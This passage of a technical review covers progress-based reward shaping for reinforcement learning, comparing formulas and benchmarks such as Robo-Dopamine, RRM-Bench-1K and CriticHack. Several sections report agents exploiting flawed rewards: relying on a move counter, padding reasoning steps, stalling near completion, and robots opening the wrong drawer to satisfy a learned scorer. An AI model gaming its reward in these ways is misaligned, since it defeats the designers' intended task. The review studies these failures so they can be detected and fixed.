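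Bruce and colleagues compared three ways of using the same estimator. The two test tasks were reaching the fourth dungeon level and finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down.

| Reward at move t | Closest formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted progress from the first screen to the current one | Full | Poor |
| Predicted progress over the last eight moves | Difference over eight moves | Best |
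| Change in predicted progress since the previous move, both measured from the screen eight moves before the current one | Difference over one move | Reasonable, but worse than the eight-move version |

They attribute the first version's failure to noise. Many routes could connect two screens hundreds of moves apart, so the predicted distance fluctuates from one move to the next. The one-move version may have a milder form of the same problem, since it takes the difference between two uncertain, nearly equal predictions.

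The size of the rewards may also explain the first version's poor result. Finding the Oracle gives a reward of 1,000 and ends the episode. Under the eight-move version, an agent that always progressed at the experts' pace would earn 0.08 per move. With a discount factor of 0.997, earning this forever is worth about 27, so the agent has little reason to put off finding the Oracle. If the weight of 0.01 also applied to the first version, an agent 500 moves into the game would earn about 5 per move, and earning that forever is worth almost 1,700, more than finding the Oracle. Bruce and colleagues don't report choosing a separate weight for each version, so the poor result could come from noise, an incentive to keep playing, or both.

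The eight-move version earned reward on four tasks where the competing methods earned none. Those methods included imitation from the same recordings and a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. All of them also received the task reward, and each agent trained for a billion moves.

The agents also played faster than people. They averaged 547 moves in the Oracle task, while an intermediate human player needed 899 in successful games. Bruce and colleagues call the agents' behaviour relatively "reckless" and say humans are much more careful. The progress reward may have encouraged this, but the discount factor on its own gave the agents a strong reason to hurry, since finding the Oracle 352 moves later reduces the discounted value of the reward by about 65%. No experiment varied the two separately, so the cause is unclear.

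NetHack displays a move counter, and an estimator that could see it relied on it almost entirely. An agent trained with that estimator explored poorly, because wandering at random also advances the counter. In effect, the progress reward became a constant reward for staying alive. The researchers hid the counter from the estimator and from every agent.

Even without the counter, only about 55% of the estimator's predictions were within 50% of the true number of moves. The agents could still learn from these predictions because they needed a rough direction rather than an exact distance. In a simple grid world, Bruce and colleagues got a useful progress reward from a demonstrator that moved at random 97.5% of the time. The demonstrator's small bias towards the goal was enough once the estimator had averaged over many runs.

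### How Robo-Dopamine estimates progress

The progress model in Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model that compares images from before and after a movement. Tan and colleagues trained it on about 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulators and people working with their hands. Its inputs include a task description, images of the start and the goal, and views from several cameras. Some of these cameras are on the robot's wrists, where they can show whether a peg has entered a hole when the gripper blocks the main view.

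Most estimators described so far use time labels. Tan and colleagues instead have people mark the images where one subtask ends and the next begins. They then sample the same number of images from each subtask and spread positions evenly over the samples. In a task with four subtasks, each covers a quarter of the scale, even if the expert spent much longer on one of them, such as inserting a peg.

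The model doesn't predict the change in position directly. It predicts a *hop*, which measures a forward movement relative to the distance left and a backward movement relative to the distance already covered:

- forward from φ(p) to φ(q): (φ(q) − φ(p)) / (1 − φ(p))
- backward from φ(p) to φ(q): (φ(q) − φ(p)) / φ(p).

Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining 0.4, so the hop is 0.5. Slipping back from 0.8 to 0.6 loses a quarter of what the robot had achieved, so the hop is −0.25. If the model predicted plain changes in position, small errors could add up and push the estimated position above 1 or below 0. With hops between −1 and 1, the estimate always stays between 0 and 1.

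The program's final score is the average of three estimates of the current position. The first adds the latest hop to the previous position, the second measures a hop forward from the start, and the third measures a hop backward from the goal. The first picks up small movements but accumulates errors over a long run. The other two don't drift, and the third is most sensitive near the end.

During training, a policy may reach states that the model has never seen and that it scores far too highly. Tan and colleagues offer an optional filter for this, based on whether the estimates from the start and the goal agree. If these are φ_F and φ_B, with an average of φ̄, the filter computes

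d = |φ_B − φ_F| / φ̄ and w = exp(−αd²).

The filter then moves the stored position towards the new estimate by an amount proportional to w. The listed setting for the simulation experiments is α = 20. With this setting, estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 give a w of about 0.52, so the filter applies roughly half the usual update. Estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 give a w of about 0.0001, so the stored position hardly moves.

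The filter can only catch errors on which the two estimates disagree. If a near miss looks like success from both directions, it passes. The filter also ignores uncertain losses of progress along with uncertain gains, so a robot that drops a part in an unfamiliar way may keep its old estimated position until the estimates agree again. Tan and colleagues don't report an experiment that removes only the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

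Because the program stores the position, the same image can also have different scores in two runs, depending on what came before. As with other changing potentials, the shaping rewards still cancel if the program subtracts the stored score. But a policy that sees only the current images can't predict its rewards perfectly, which may slow learning.

### The shaping rule and its ablation

The reward in Robo-Dopamine is the discounted difference plus a completion reward:

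r = r_gold + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Here r_gold is 1 if the estimated position φ(s′) is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. This lets the robot practise without a person judging every attempt. It also weakens the guarantee of the shaping theorem, because r_gold comes from the same estimator as the shaping reward. If the estimator gives 0.96 to a plug resting on the rim of its socket, leaving the plug there counts as completing the task, and exact shaping preserves that mistake.

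Tan and colleagues tested how well their model judges finished attempts, using 180 recordings of stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. It correctly sorted 92.8% of them into success, partial success and failure. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, managed 83.9% and often mistook near misses for successes. The test used a different rule from the 0.95 threshold, so it doesn't give the error rate of the completion reward, but the model's 13 errors show that wrong completion rewards are a real risk.

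The proof of invariance also assumes an endless episode, where the discounted final potential shrinks to zero. On the real robots, γ was 0.98. If an attempt stopped after 100 steps at position 0.9 and the program did not reset the potential to zero, the agent would keep a shaping reward of about 0.12, so the condition on final states still matters in practice.

To use the system on a new task, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the progress model on one human demonstration. They then compared the whole system with reinforcement learning from a completion reward alone. "Attempts" is the number of episodes an agent needed to reach 80% of its final success rate.

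| Tasks | Completion reward: success | Attempts | Robo-Dopamine: success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (10 tasks) | 79.9% | 560 | 81.0% | 395 |
| Real robots (8 tasks) | 68.0% | 183 | 95.2% | 150 |

The simulation results are what we would expect from the theorem. Both agents ended up performing almost equally well, but the one with shaping needed about 30% fewer attempts. On the real robots, the final success rates differed by 27 percentage points. Shaping can produce this gap without changing the best policy if the agent rewarded only for completion hasn't found that policy by the end of training.

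Tan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on three of the real-robot tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Step-by-step estimate only | 70.0% |
| Estimate from the start only | 65.7% |
| No fine-tuning on a demonstration | 63.2% |
| Estimate from the goal only | 62.5% |
| No policy-invariant shaping | 41.3% |

Removing policy-invariant shaping hurt performance the most. Tan and colleagues report that the agent reached "good-enough" states and stayed there without completing the task, which they take as confirmation of the semantic trap. They don't specify what reward this agent received or whether it kept the completion reward. Their appendix derives the trap for the plain difference, φ(s′) − φ(s), which suggests that they used this difference in the experiment.

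That second omission makes a large difference. In the earlier example of a risky last step, an agent waits safely at 0.9, success takes it to 1, and failure leaves it at 0.5 for good. These are the chances of success it would need before trying to finish, assuming that completion pays its bonus once:

| Reward | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|
| Plain difference alone | 0.8 |
| Plain difference and a completion reward of 1 | 0.27 |
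| Discounted difference and a completion reward of 1 | Any chance above 0 |
| Full reward alone, with completion ending the episode | Never tries |

If the agent lost its completion reward along with the factor γ, the missing reward could explain most of its stalling. If it kept the completion reward, it should have stalled only when insertion was fairly unlikely to succeed, and being able to retry a failed insertion would limit stalling to even lower odds of success. The observed stalling would then need another cause, such as an estimator that doesn't distinguish a nearly inserted peg from an inserted one.

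The ablation is therefore good evidence that the full reward rule works much better than whatever replaced it, but weaker evidence about the effect of multiplying by γ. Testing the plain difference with the same completion reward would settle that question, ideally with results for each task. The ablated agent also succeeded less often than agents with only a completion reward, which averaged 68.0% on all eight tasks. The sets of tasks differ, but a badly designed progress reward may well be worse than no progress reward.

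In one demonstration of the trained system, a person moved the target while the robot was inserting a block. The robot missed and the estimated position dropped sharply, but the policy realigned the block and finished the task. A reward for position can encourage this kind of recovery because it subtracts credit when the robot loses progress and restores it when the robot regains that progress.

### Better progress scores under one formula

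*Event2Reward* and *Grana*, both from 2026, keep the formula fixed and ask whether better progress scores produce better policies.

*Event2Reward* uses exact shaping, with a potential of 0 in final states and an estimator that stays fixed while the policy trains.

The estimator is designed for attempts that go wrong. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it and picks it up again. Time labels increase throughout the attempt, so an estimator trained on them may estimate that progress increases during the drop, which would reward the action that caused it. Annotators can't say exactly how much progress remains after the drop, but they can see that it is less than before the drop or after the recovery. They therefore mark the events and the moments to compare, without assigning numbers.

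For a drop followed by a recovery, the training penalty for a state in between is

[p − min(p_before, p_after) + m]²,

or 0 if the expression in brackets is negative. Here p is the estimated progress after the drop and m is a required margin. If the estimates before the drop and after the recovery are 0.60 and 0.55 and the margin is 0.10, the penalty disappears once p is 0.45 or lower. Time labels from clean successful runs fix the rest of the scale. The scale matters because a reward based on differences depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as their order.

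A language model and human annotators labelled the events independently. On 8,146 recordings from one source, they chose the same main category 87.56% of the time, and reviewers settled the disagreements.

In the main real-robot comparison, every agent trained for 30 minutes. Robometer is an earlier reward model trained on time labels, success labels and comparisons between whole attempts.

| Tasks | Completion reward only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
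|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertion tasks | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three other manipulation tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

On 40 simulated tasks, the new estimator raised average success by 18.16 percentage points over the completion reward alone. It beat the best competing method in each of the four task groups by 9.96 to 13.76 points.

These numbers measure how much the agents learned in a fixed amount of practice. If exact shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the gaps should narrow with longer training, as long as the agents with worse rewards explore enough to catch up. The gains still matter, because half an hour of robot time is a realistic budget and a reward that takes a week to reach the same result may be useless.

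Smaller experiments on four simulated tasks isolate the effect of the training labels. All versions started from the same estimator, which had learned from time labels, and then received different further training. Each was used to train policies from the same starting point for 1.2 million steps, with five random seeds. Combining time labels with comparisons inside an attempt gave better policies than using either alone, and better policies than combining time labels with judgements about which of two whole attempts was better. A difference reward needs information about when the robot lost the cup, which an overall judgement that the attempt failed doesn't provide.

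Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use plain differences for tasks that can take several minutes, such as assembling a model aeroplane. Their estimator receives a list of subtasks, picks the one the robot is working on and estimates progress within it. If the robot has completed k of K subtasks and a fraction p of the next one, its position is (k + p)/K. A robot halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks is at 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it is inserting, its position falls to 6/9, and it keeps credit for the six completed subtasks.

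This makes the penalty for a failure proportionate to the work lost, as long as earlier subtasks stay completed. If the robot also knocks off the wing it attached earlier, the formula lowers its position only when the estimator switches back to the wing subtask. As in Robo-Dopamine, the expert's speed doesn't determine how much each subtask is worth.

Resetting a subtask after a failure can still make an agent cautious. Suppose the agent is nine-tenths of the way through the last of nine subtasks. Finishing would earn 0.1/9, or about 0.011, while dropping the screw would lose 0.9/9, or 0.1. If there is no completion reward, no discounting and no second try, the agent should attempt the last movement only if its chance of success is above 0.9.

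Cao and colleagues use the scores in two ways. For offline reinforcement learning, they divide each recorded run into short sequences of H actions and reward each sequence with

Σ_{j=0}^{H−1} γʲ[φ(s_{t+j+1}) − φ(s_{t+j})].

Grouping actions this way doesn't restore the guarantee of exact shaping. Over a run, the discounted rewards add up to the plain difference return, including the leftover terms that favour spending time at high positions. Offline training probably limits the harm, as it seemed to do for the minimum-distance reward.

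They also use progress to decide which recorded actions a policy should copy. An action followed by a large gain gets a high weight, and one followed by a loss gets a low weight. This method, *progress-weighted behaviour cloning*, doesn't add up rewards over an episode, so the arguments about cancelling terms don't apply. However, it uses only the immediate change in progress, so an action that sets up a success ten steps later may get no more weight than an idle one.

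On two assembly tasks lasting three to five minutes, progress-weighted copying succeeded more often than ordinary copying when both started from the same policy and used the same data. This shows that progress differences contain useful information about individual actions, but not that the plain difference is a better reward than the full or discounted version.

Their other policy comparisons hold the data, initial policy and training method fixed and vary only the estimator. On 50 tasks it hadn't trained on, Grana's progress errors were 20.7% lower than the best competitor's. Across four estimators, lower error went with equal or higher policy success on both offline training tasks. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result supports checking an estimator's accuracy before testing it on a robot.

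### Language-model agents and padding

The same choice of formula arises when a second model scores each step of a language model's solution. If every correct step scores 0.8, a five-step solution earns 4, and adding ten trivial but correct steps raises the total to 12. If a correct final answer earns only 1, the model gains far more by padding its solution than by getting the answer right.

Gao and colleagues (2024) used differences between the scores of successive steps to remove the incentive to pad an answer with repeated reasoning. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel when the differences are added up, so ten extra steps with the same score add nothing. A score for whether a step is correct can stay high throughout a solution that makes no progress, while a position along a demonstration should rise only as the work nears completion. Differences therefore remove the reward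 for padding with either kind of score, but they reward useful work only if the score measures progress.

*ProCredit* (2026) rewards language-model agents for differences in progress, whereas *Tev*, the method for long tasks described earlier, gives lasting credit for partial work by design. The better choice depends on whether the agent already succeeds on some attempts. If it does, a reward that cancels over the episode can help it learn which steps mattered without rewarding a failure that got far as much as a success. If every attempt fails, exact shaping with a final potential of 0 doesn't help a training method that compares totals, because all attempts from the same starting point still get the same undiscounted total. Lasting credit gives the attempt that got furthest a higher total, so the method can reinforce it.

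## Tests of learned progress scores: recorded failures and policies that exploit them

A good reward formula is of limited use if the progress score it relies on is wrong. In a successful demonstration, several things advance together: time passes, the arm goes through its usual motions, the scene looks more like the final frame, and more of the task gets done. An estimator trained on time labels can therefore reach a low training error by tracking any of these. The NetHack estimator relied on the move counter for this reason. A robot's camera shows no counter, but the arm's familiar motions indicate elapsed time almost as well.

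When something goes wrong, time, motion and achievement no longer advance together. For example, if a robot sweeps its gripper across a table without holding a cloth, time passes and the motion looks right, but the stain remains.

### Why frame order is a weak test

Researchers often test a progress estimator with *value-order correlation* (VOC). They run the estimator on videos of successful attempts and calculate how strongly its scores correlate with the order of the frames. A VOC of 1 means the score rises from each frame to the next.

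This test can't show whether the estimator measures achievement, because the videos contain few setbacks. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this with a control that outputs the elapsed time without using the video. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any of the 27 evaluators they tested, although it can never detect a failure.

The success of a trained policy depends on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and how well the agent explores, as well as on the progress estimator, so it isn't a clean test of the estimator. A direct test needs videos in which the robot's achievement doesn't rise steadily with time, with labels for what it had achieved at each moment.

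### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang and colleagues built such a test, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. The videos cover 52 tasks and five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. The failures occurred naturally during these runs.

Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot completed, failed, lost or regained each part of the task. A program turned these events into a reference score that falls when the robot undoes something it had achieved. The score fell at least once in more than half of the attempts. In more than a third, its final value differed from a tally that only counts completed actions.

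The benchmark has four sets of contrasts:

- In the first set, the robot makes the right motion without the right effect, such as pressing a switch that doesn't flip. An attempt that achieves the effect should score higher.
- The second covers broken constraints. The robot may grasp, carry and release an object correctly but put it in the wrong place, or do the steps in a forbidden order.
- The third compares achievements that last with achievements that the robot later loses. The score should fall when the loss occurs.
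- The fourth shows attempts from a camera that misses the decisive evidence. An evaluator should say that it can't tell, or at least become less certain.

The 27 evaluators were 19 specialised robot models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. In the main test, the researchers sampled the videos once per second. Whenever the reference score changed between samples, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. If the evaluator's score didn't change, they counted that as a mistake.

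About nine in ten of these changes were rises, so an evaluator that always answered "rising" would be right about that often. Falls are therefore the informative part of the test. *Precision* is the share of predicted falls that were real, *recall* is the share of real falls that the evaluator found, and *F1* combines the two and is low if either is low. The table also gives the rank agreement between final scores and how much of the task the robot had completed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

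| Evaluator | What it does | VOC | Agreement of final scores | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | Grades an attempt from 1 to 5 | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | Reasons about progress in a video | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 8B version | Compares images before and after a movement | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
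| Robometer-4B | Estimates progress, success and preference | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | Estimates changes in progress and diagnoses them | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose model, given frames from the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Robo-Dopamine and Robometer are almost equal at detecting falls, but Robometer's VOC is twice as high. RoboReward has a high VOC but the lowest F1 for falls of the six models in the table. The comparison is a little unfair to RoboReward because its five grades are meant for finished attempts and are too coarse to register most changes during an attempt.

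No evaluator reliably tracked when the robot's progress dropped. Some left their scores unchanged, while many specialised models predicted drops that had not happened. The median specialised model predicted a drop on a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress. Accuracy also depends on how researchers query a model. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two images at a time, it found 35.5% of the drops, but only 32.6% of the drops it predicted were real. With frames from the whole video, it found 24.4% of the drops, and 73.6% of those it predicted were real.

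Broken constraints were the hardest contrast for moment-by-moment scores. General-purpose models often detected a dropped object, but they predicted a fall in progress after a wrong placement barely more often than they did overall. Specialised models did better on wrong placements, but none detected more than half of these falls. Dropping an object is visibly a step back, but putting it in the wrong place looks like success unless the evaluator compares the destination with the instruction.

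The evaluators responded more clearly when a robot undid its progress. In one attempt, a robot returning books to a shelf knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators for this attempt. Five lowered their scores after the fall, but PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before it.

Hiding the decisive camera view made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none had a way to indicate that evidence was missing. Most evaluators that compared pairs of images still gave scores indicating progress when the views contained no evidence about the task. Models with a separate input for each camera did better with three cameras, including the one with the poor view, than with a single good view.

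Liang and colleagues conclude that moment-by-moment scores follow the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task. For nearly two-thirds of the evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the reference score on most attempts that had setbacks or ended unfinished.

Final scores were much more useful. The best evaluators gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. RoboReward responded poorly to falls but was among the best at filtering finished attempts, so a score that makes a bad reward can still be good enough for selecting training data.

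The benchmark deliberately collects cases that are rare in ordinary attempts, so its results don't show how often a score would fail in normal use. But these cases can become more common during training, because a policy moves towards whatever scores well, including mistakes.

### When people disagree with the score

A robot can also complete a task in a way that people would reject. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgements of recorded robot attempts. The recordings came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues didn't train a policy on the scores.

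The three models were Robo-Dopamine, ReWiND and GVL. ReWiND learns from successful videos and artificial failures made from them. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-5, to estimate progress without further training. The researchers took every pair of attempts at the same task that people had scored differently and checked whether each model ranked the two attempts in the same order as people did.

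The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low to mid-60s in percent for reorienting objects and pouring. For using tools, it was 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In one example, the researchers' own robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another example, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

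Some of the ranking disagreement may come from the formula, because Tian and colleagues ranked attempts by adding up the reward at every frame. If that reward is a position, as it is in ReWiND, the sum is the full reward. Suppose one robot quickly reaches position 0.6 and stays there for 100 frames, while another progresses evenly from 0 to 1 over the same 100 frames. The first earns 60 and the second about 50, so the unfinished attempt ranks higher even if every estimate is correct. The lid and nuts examples are better evidence of wrong estimates, because the scores stayed high or kept rising during a visible mistake.

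### Training a policy against the score

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against such a score. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. They called an attempt a *wrong-object failure* if the robot missed this target and opened the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further.

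Every policy started from the same imitation-trained policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training then took 5,040 episodes. The main reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of the episode. This isn't a position reward, so the experiment tests a learned score without the complications of the formulas discussed earlier. The control runs received the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. These are the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy:

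| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's progress score, with a penalty per step | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 points more with Robometer's success probability than with the simulator's signal (95% interval ±3.8 points), and they rose in all five Robometer runs. Judged only by success rate, all four rewards would have appeared to work.

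The progress score is the closest of the four to a position reward. At each step, the robot receives its estimated progress minus 1, until the estimated probability of success passes 0.6 and the rewards stop. Every reward before that point is negative or zero, so the robot gains by triggering the success detector early. In a separate set of 4,464 attempts, the detector fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes, and it fired about 60 steps sooner on the failures. Because the formula favors early detection, it made the detector's mistake more harmful.

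The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues took policies trained in simulation and ran 120 trials on the arm for each reward. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the policies trained on true completion in 10.0%. The size of the difference between the Robometer and true-completion policies is uncertain, with an interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points.

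In the basketball task, the agent skipped a hard step and still matched the later frames. In the drawer task, the robot performs all the instructed actions on the wrong object.

### Predicting which failures will grow

When Robometer compared a random success with a random failure from the policy before training, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of the failures had achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the pair correctly only 54% of the time.

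Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training with a penalty on departing from the original policy. If π₀ is the original policy's distribution over attempts and β is the strength of the penalty, the best new distribution is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β),

where τ is an attempt and r(τ) is its reward. Attempts with higher rewards become more common. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all attempts.

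In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly its group's average and β were 1, successes would rise from 17.2% to 23.2% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 18.4%. Both would replace attempts that had achieved little, so wrong-object failures can become more common without scoring higher than successes.

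With weaker penalties, the highest scores matter more. In another set of drawer experiments, with about 21,000 attempts, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. In a simpler training setup that concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, opening the wrong drawer became the dominant behaviour and success fell.

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. They made their predictions before training. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy was a direct alternative to stacking the target. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, and training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two arrangements where the explanation predicted no increase, the rate fell from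 18% to 0%.

The same comparison works as a check before training. The designer runs the original policy, labels the outcomes, scores the attempts and looks for a failure that scores above the attempts it would replace. The check was correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, a small fraction of one training run. But the designer has to know which failures to label, and training can produce failures that the original policy never showed.

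For simulated training, Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the new images showed it in its original position. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the simulator's signal.

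A simpler repair gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The original policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes it also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. Training on this rule cut successes to 25.

### A wrong estimate or a wrong formula

An agent may stall at position 0.9 because the formula rewards waiting there, even if the position estimate is correct. It may also stop with a plug on the rim of a socket because the estimator scores this as a finished insertion. Exact shaping fixes the first problem but does not correct the estimate in the second.

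Exact shaping can still limit the damage from a wrong estimate if the task reward comes from a reliable source. Suppose an estimator makes one of two mistakes. It jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 for one step and then returns to 0.5, or it stays at 0.8 for the last ten steps after the robot has really fallen back to 0. Without discounting, the mistakes add the following amounts to the agent's total reward, assuming that it never really gets past 0.5 in the first case or 0.8 in the second:

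| Reward | Brief jump to 0.9 | Missed fall at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.4 | 8 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.8 |
| Best-so-far | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exact shaping, with a correct task reward | 0 | 0 |

The missed fall doesn't affect the best-so-far reward, which never subtracts credit when the score falls. But this reward also never removes credit given for a false new best, so it is a poor match for estimators that fluctuate. Under the difference reward, a false jump in the score and its later return cancel out, adding only noise.

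The zeros in the last row depend on the correct task reward, so they no longer hold if the estimator also decides when the task is complete, as in Robo-Dopamine. The drawer experiments had this problem because the learned score was the only reward. The remaining option is to improve the score.

### Lowering scores on the agent's own states

Early in training, an agent reaches many states that don't appear in any demonstration, and an estimator may give some of them high scores. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces these scores while the policy trains, using a method called push-back.

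Their estimator takes an initial image, the current image and a goal image. It predicts a mean progress μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses its uncertainty. In an expert video, the target for μ is the current frame's position between the other two. The agent's reward at each step is

μ − 0.4H,

where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. This is a full reward with a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is large: if σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward falls by 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44, which is nearly half of the progress scale.

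Push-back samples images from the agent's recent attempts, multiplies their predicted progress by 0.9, and trains the estimator towards the lower values. The estimator also keeps training on expert videos with the usual labels. If an image appears only in the agent's attempts, no expert label counteracts these reductions, and twenty of them, each fully learned, would lower its score to 12% of its original value.

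If the agent behaves like the expert, the two kinds of training pull the same image in opposite directions. Let δ be its expert label. When both kinds of sample have equal weight, the pulls balance where

(μ − δ) + 0.1μ = 0,

so μ = δ/1.1, about 9% too low. If the agent's samples had five times the weight, the score would settle a third too low. A good new route that the expert never used fares worse, since its score keeps falling towards 0. The estimator of Lee and colleagues has the same drawback when it learns from the agent's runs.

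Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six Meta-World tasks with five random seeds and no reward from the environment. Push-back helped most with opening a door and hammering. On opening a drawer and reaching for a target position, the estimator did better than every competing method even without push-back.

Push-back seems to have hurt performance on the reaching task. The agent succeeded often after only 10% of training, but its return then declined, and the decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suggest the method had started to penalise behaviour close to the expert's. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the calculation above. They also suggest varying the factor of 0.9 during training, which could help if push-back became weaker as the agent improved.

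*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses a similar estimator for robots that learn a series of tasks. It trains predictions on the agent's images towards a mean of 0 with high uncertainty, instead of lowering the current prediction by 10%, so a clumsy attempt and an excellent one get the same low target. A separate weight controls how strongly this push-back competes with the expert labels. *ProgAgent* outperformed *Rank2Reward* on Meta-World, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this to show what push-back contributed.

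ProgAgent rewards the agent with the discounted difference and says this guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee holds only when this difference is added to a task reward, but ProgAgent trains on the difference alone. If an episode ends and the final state keeps its potential, the agent is in effect rewarded for its last estimated position, even if that estimate is wrong.

Push-back treats everything the agent does as suspect. The uncertainty penalty of Lee and colleagues and Robo-Dopamine's consistency filter target only predictions that disagree with each other. This makes them less likely to punish good new behaviour, but they miss mistakes that all the predictions share.

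### Reversed videos and real failures

Training on failures is a more direct way to teach an estimator that progress can be lost. Real failures are scarce in robot datasets, so ReWiND makes artificial ones by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that later frames show less progress. It also marks the position of only the first frame, to stop the estimator from judging progress by the frame number.

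Tian and colleagues write the training loss for one video as

Σ_t [(r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)²],

where r_t is the score for frame t of a successful video with T frames, and r_t⁻ is the score for a frame of an artificial failure. The first term fits ordinary time labels and the second pushes scores for the artificial failure towards 0.

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their estimator with and without reversed frames, then used each version to sort 36 real robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. The version trained with reversed frames got 35 right, and the version trained without them got 30. But the version without them had a slightly lower error on held-out demonstrations, 0.008 compared with 0.009, so choosing by accuracy on demonstrations would have picked the version that was worse at sorting real attempts.

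A reversed video only roughly imitates failure. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls and perhaps rolls away, which looks nothing like a careful lift played backwards. Liang and colleagues make this objection, and the rise in ReWiND's score during the nut spill is consistent with it. Reversal may also teach the estimator to penalise useful backward movements, such as letting go of an object to get a better grip.

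Real failures help, but the format matters. Tian and colleagues added examples of bad attempts to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference.
- Descriptions with images from real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking up and pushing objects.
- Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10% even on pouring and using tools.

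The researchers had no true moment-by-moment scores, so they sampled ten sets of scores from GVL itself and kept a set that ranked two attempts in the same order as a person had. These examples came from the tasks they tested the model on, so a new task may need its own failures and human judgements.

A model trained on failure examples mostly learns the distinctions those examples contain. RoboReward's training data includes shortened attempts, real failures and videos paired with the wrong instruction. Yet its larger version, RoboReward-8B, gave the same average score, 0.95, to the original drawer policy's successes and its wrong-object failures. VLAC-Cut was trained on attempts with failures and recoveries, and was the best specialised model at detecting falls from one camera. But it missed most lost achievements, and gave a final score typical of success to at least half of the failures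 in the first two contrasts.

For the drawer problem, Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object. A designer would have to anticipate each such mistake or find it by running the policy.

### Labels based on stages

Time labels can also be wrong for successful attempts. Folding a T-shirt may take much longer if the shirt starts crumpled than if it starts flat. Chen and colleagues found that the same state, a fully flattened shirt, could have a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

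Their method, SARM, has people mark where each stage of a demonstration begins and ends. It then calculates the average share of a demonstration that each stage takes. For a frame in stage k, the label is

y = P_{k−1} + a_k τ,

where a_k is the average share of stage k, P_{k−1} is the combined share of the earlier stages, and τ rises from 0 to 1 within the stage. If grasping takes 10% of the time on average and flattening takes 50%, a shirt that has just become flat always has a label of 0.6. One part of the estimator identifies the stage and another estimates progress within it.

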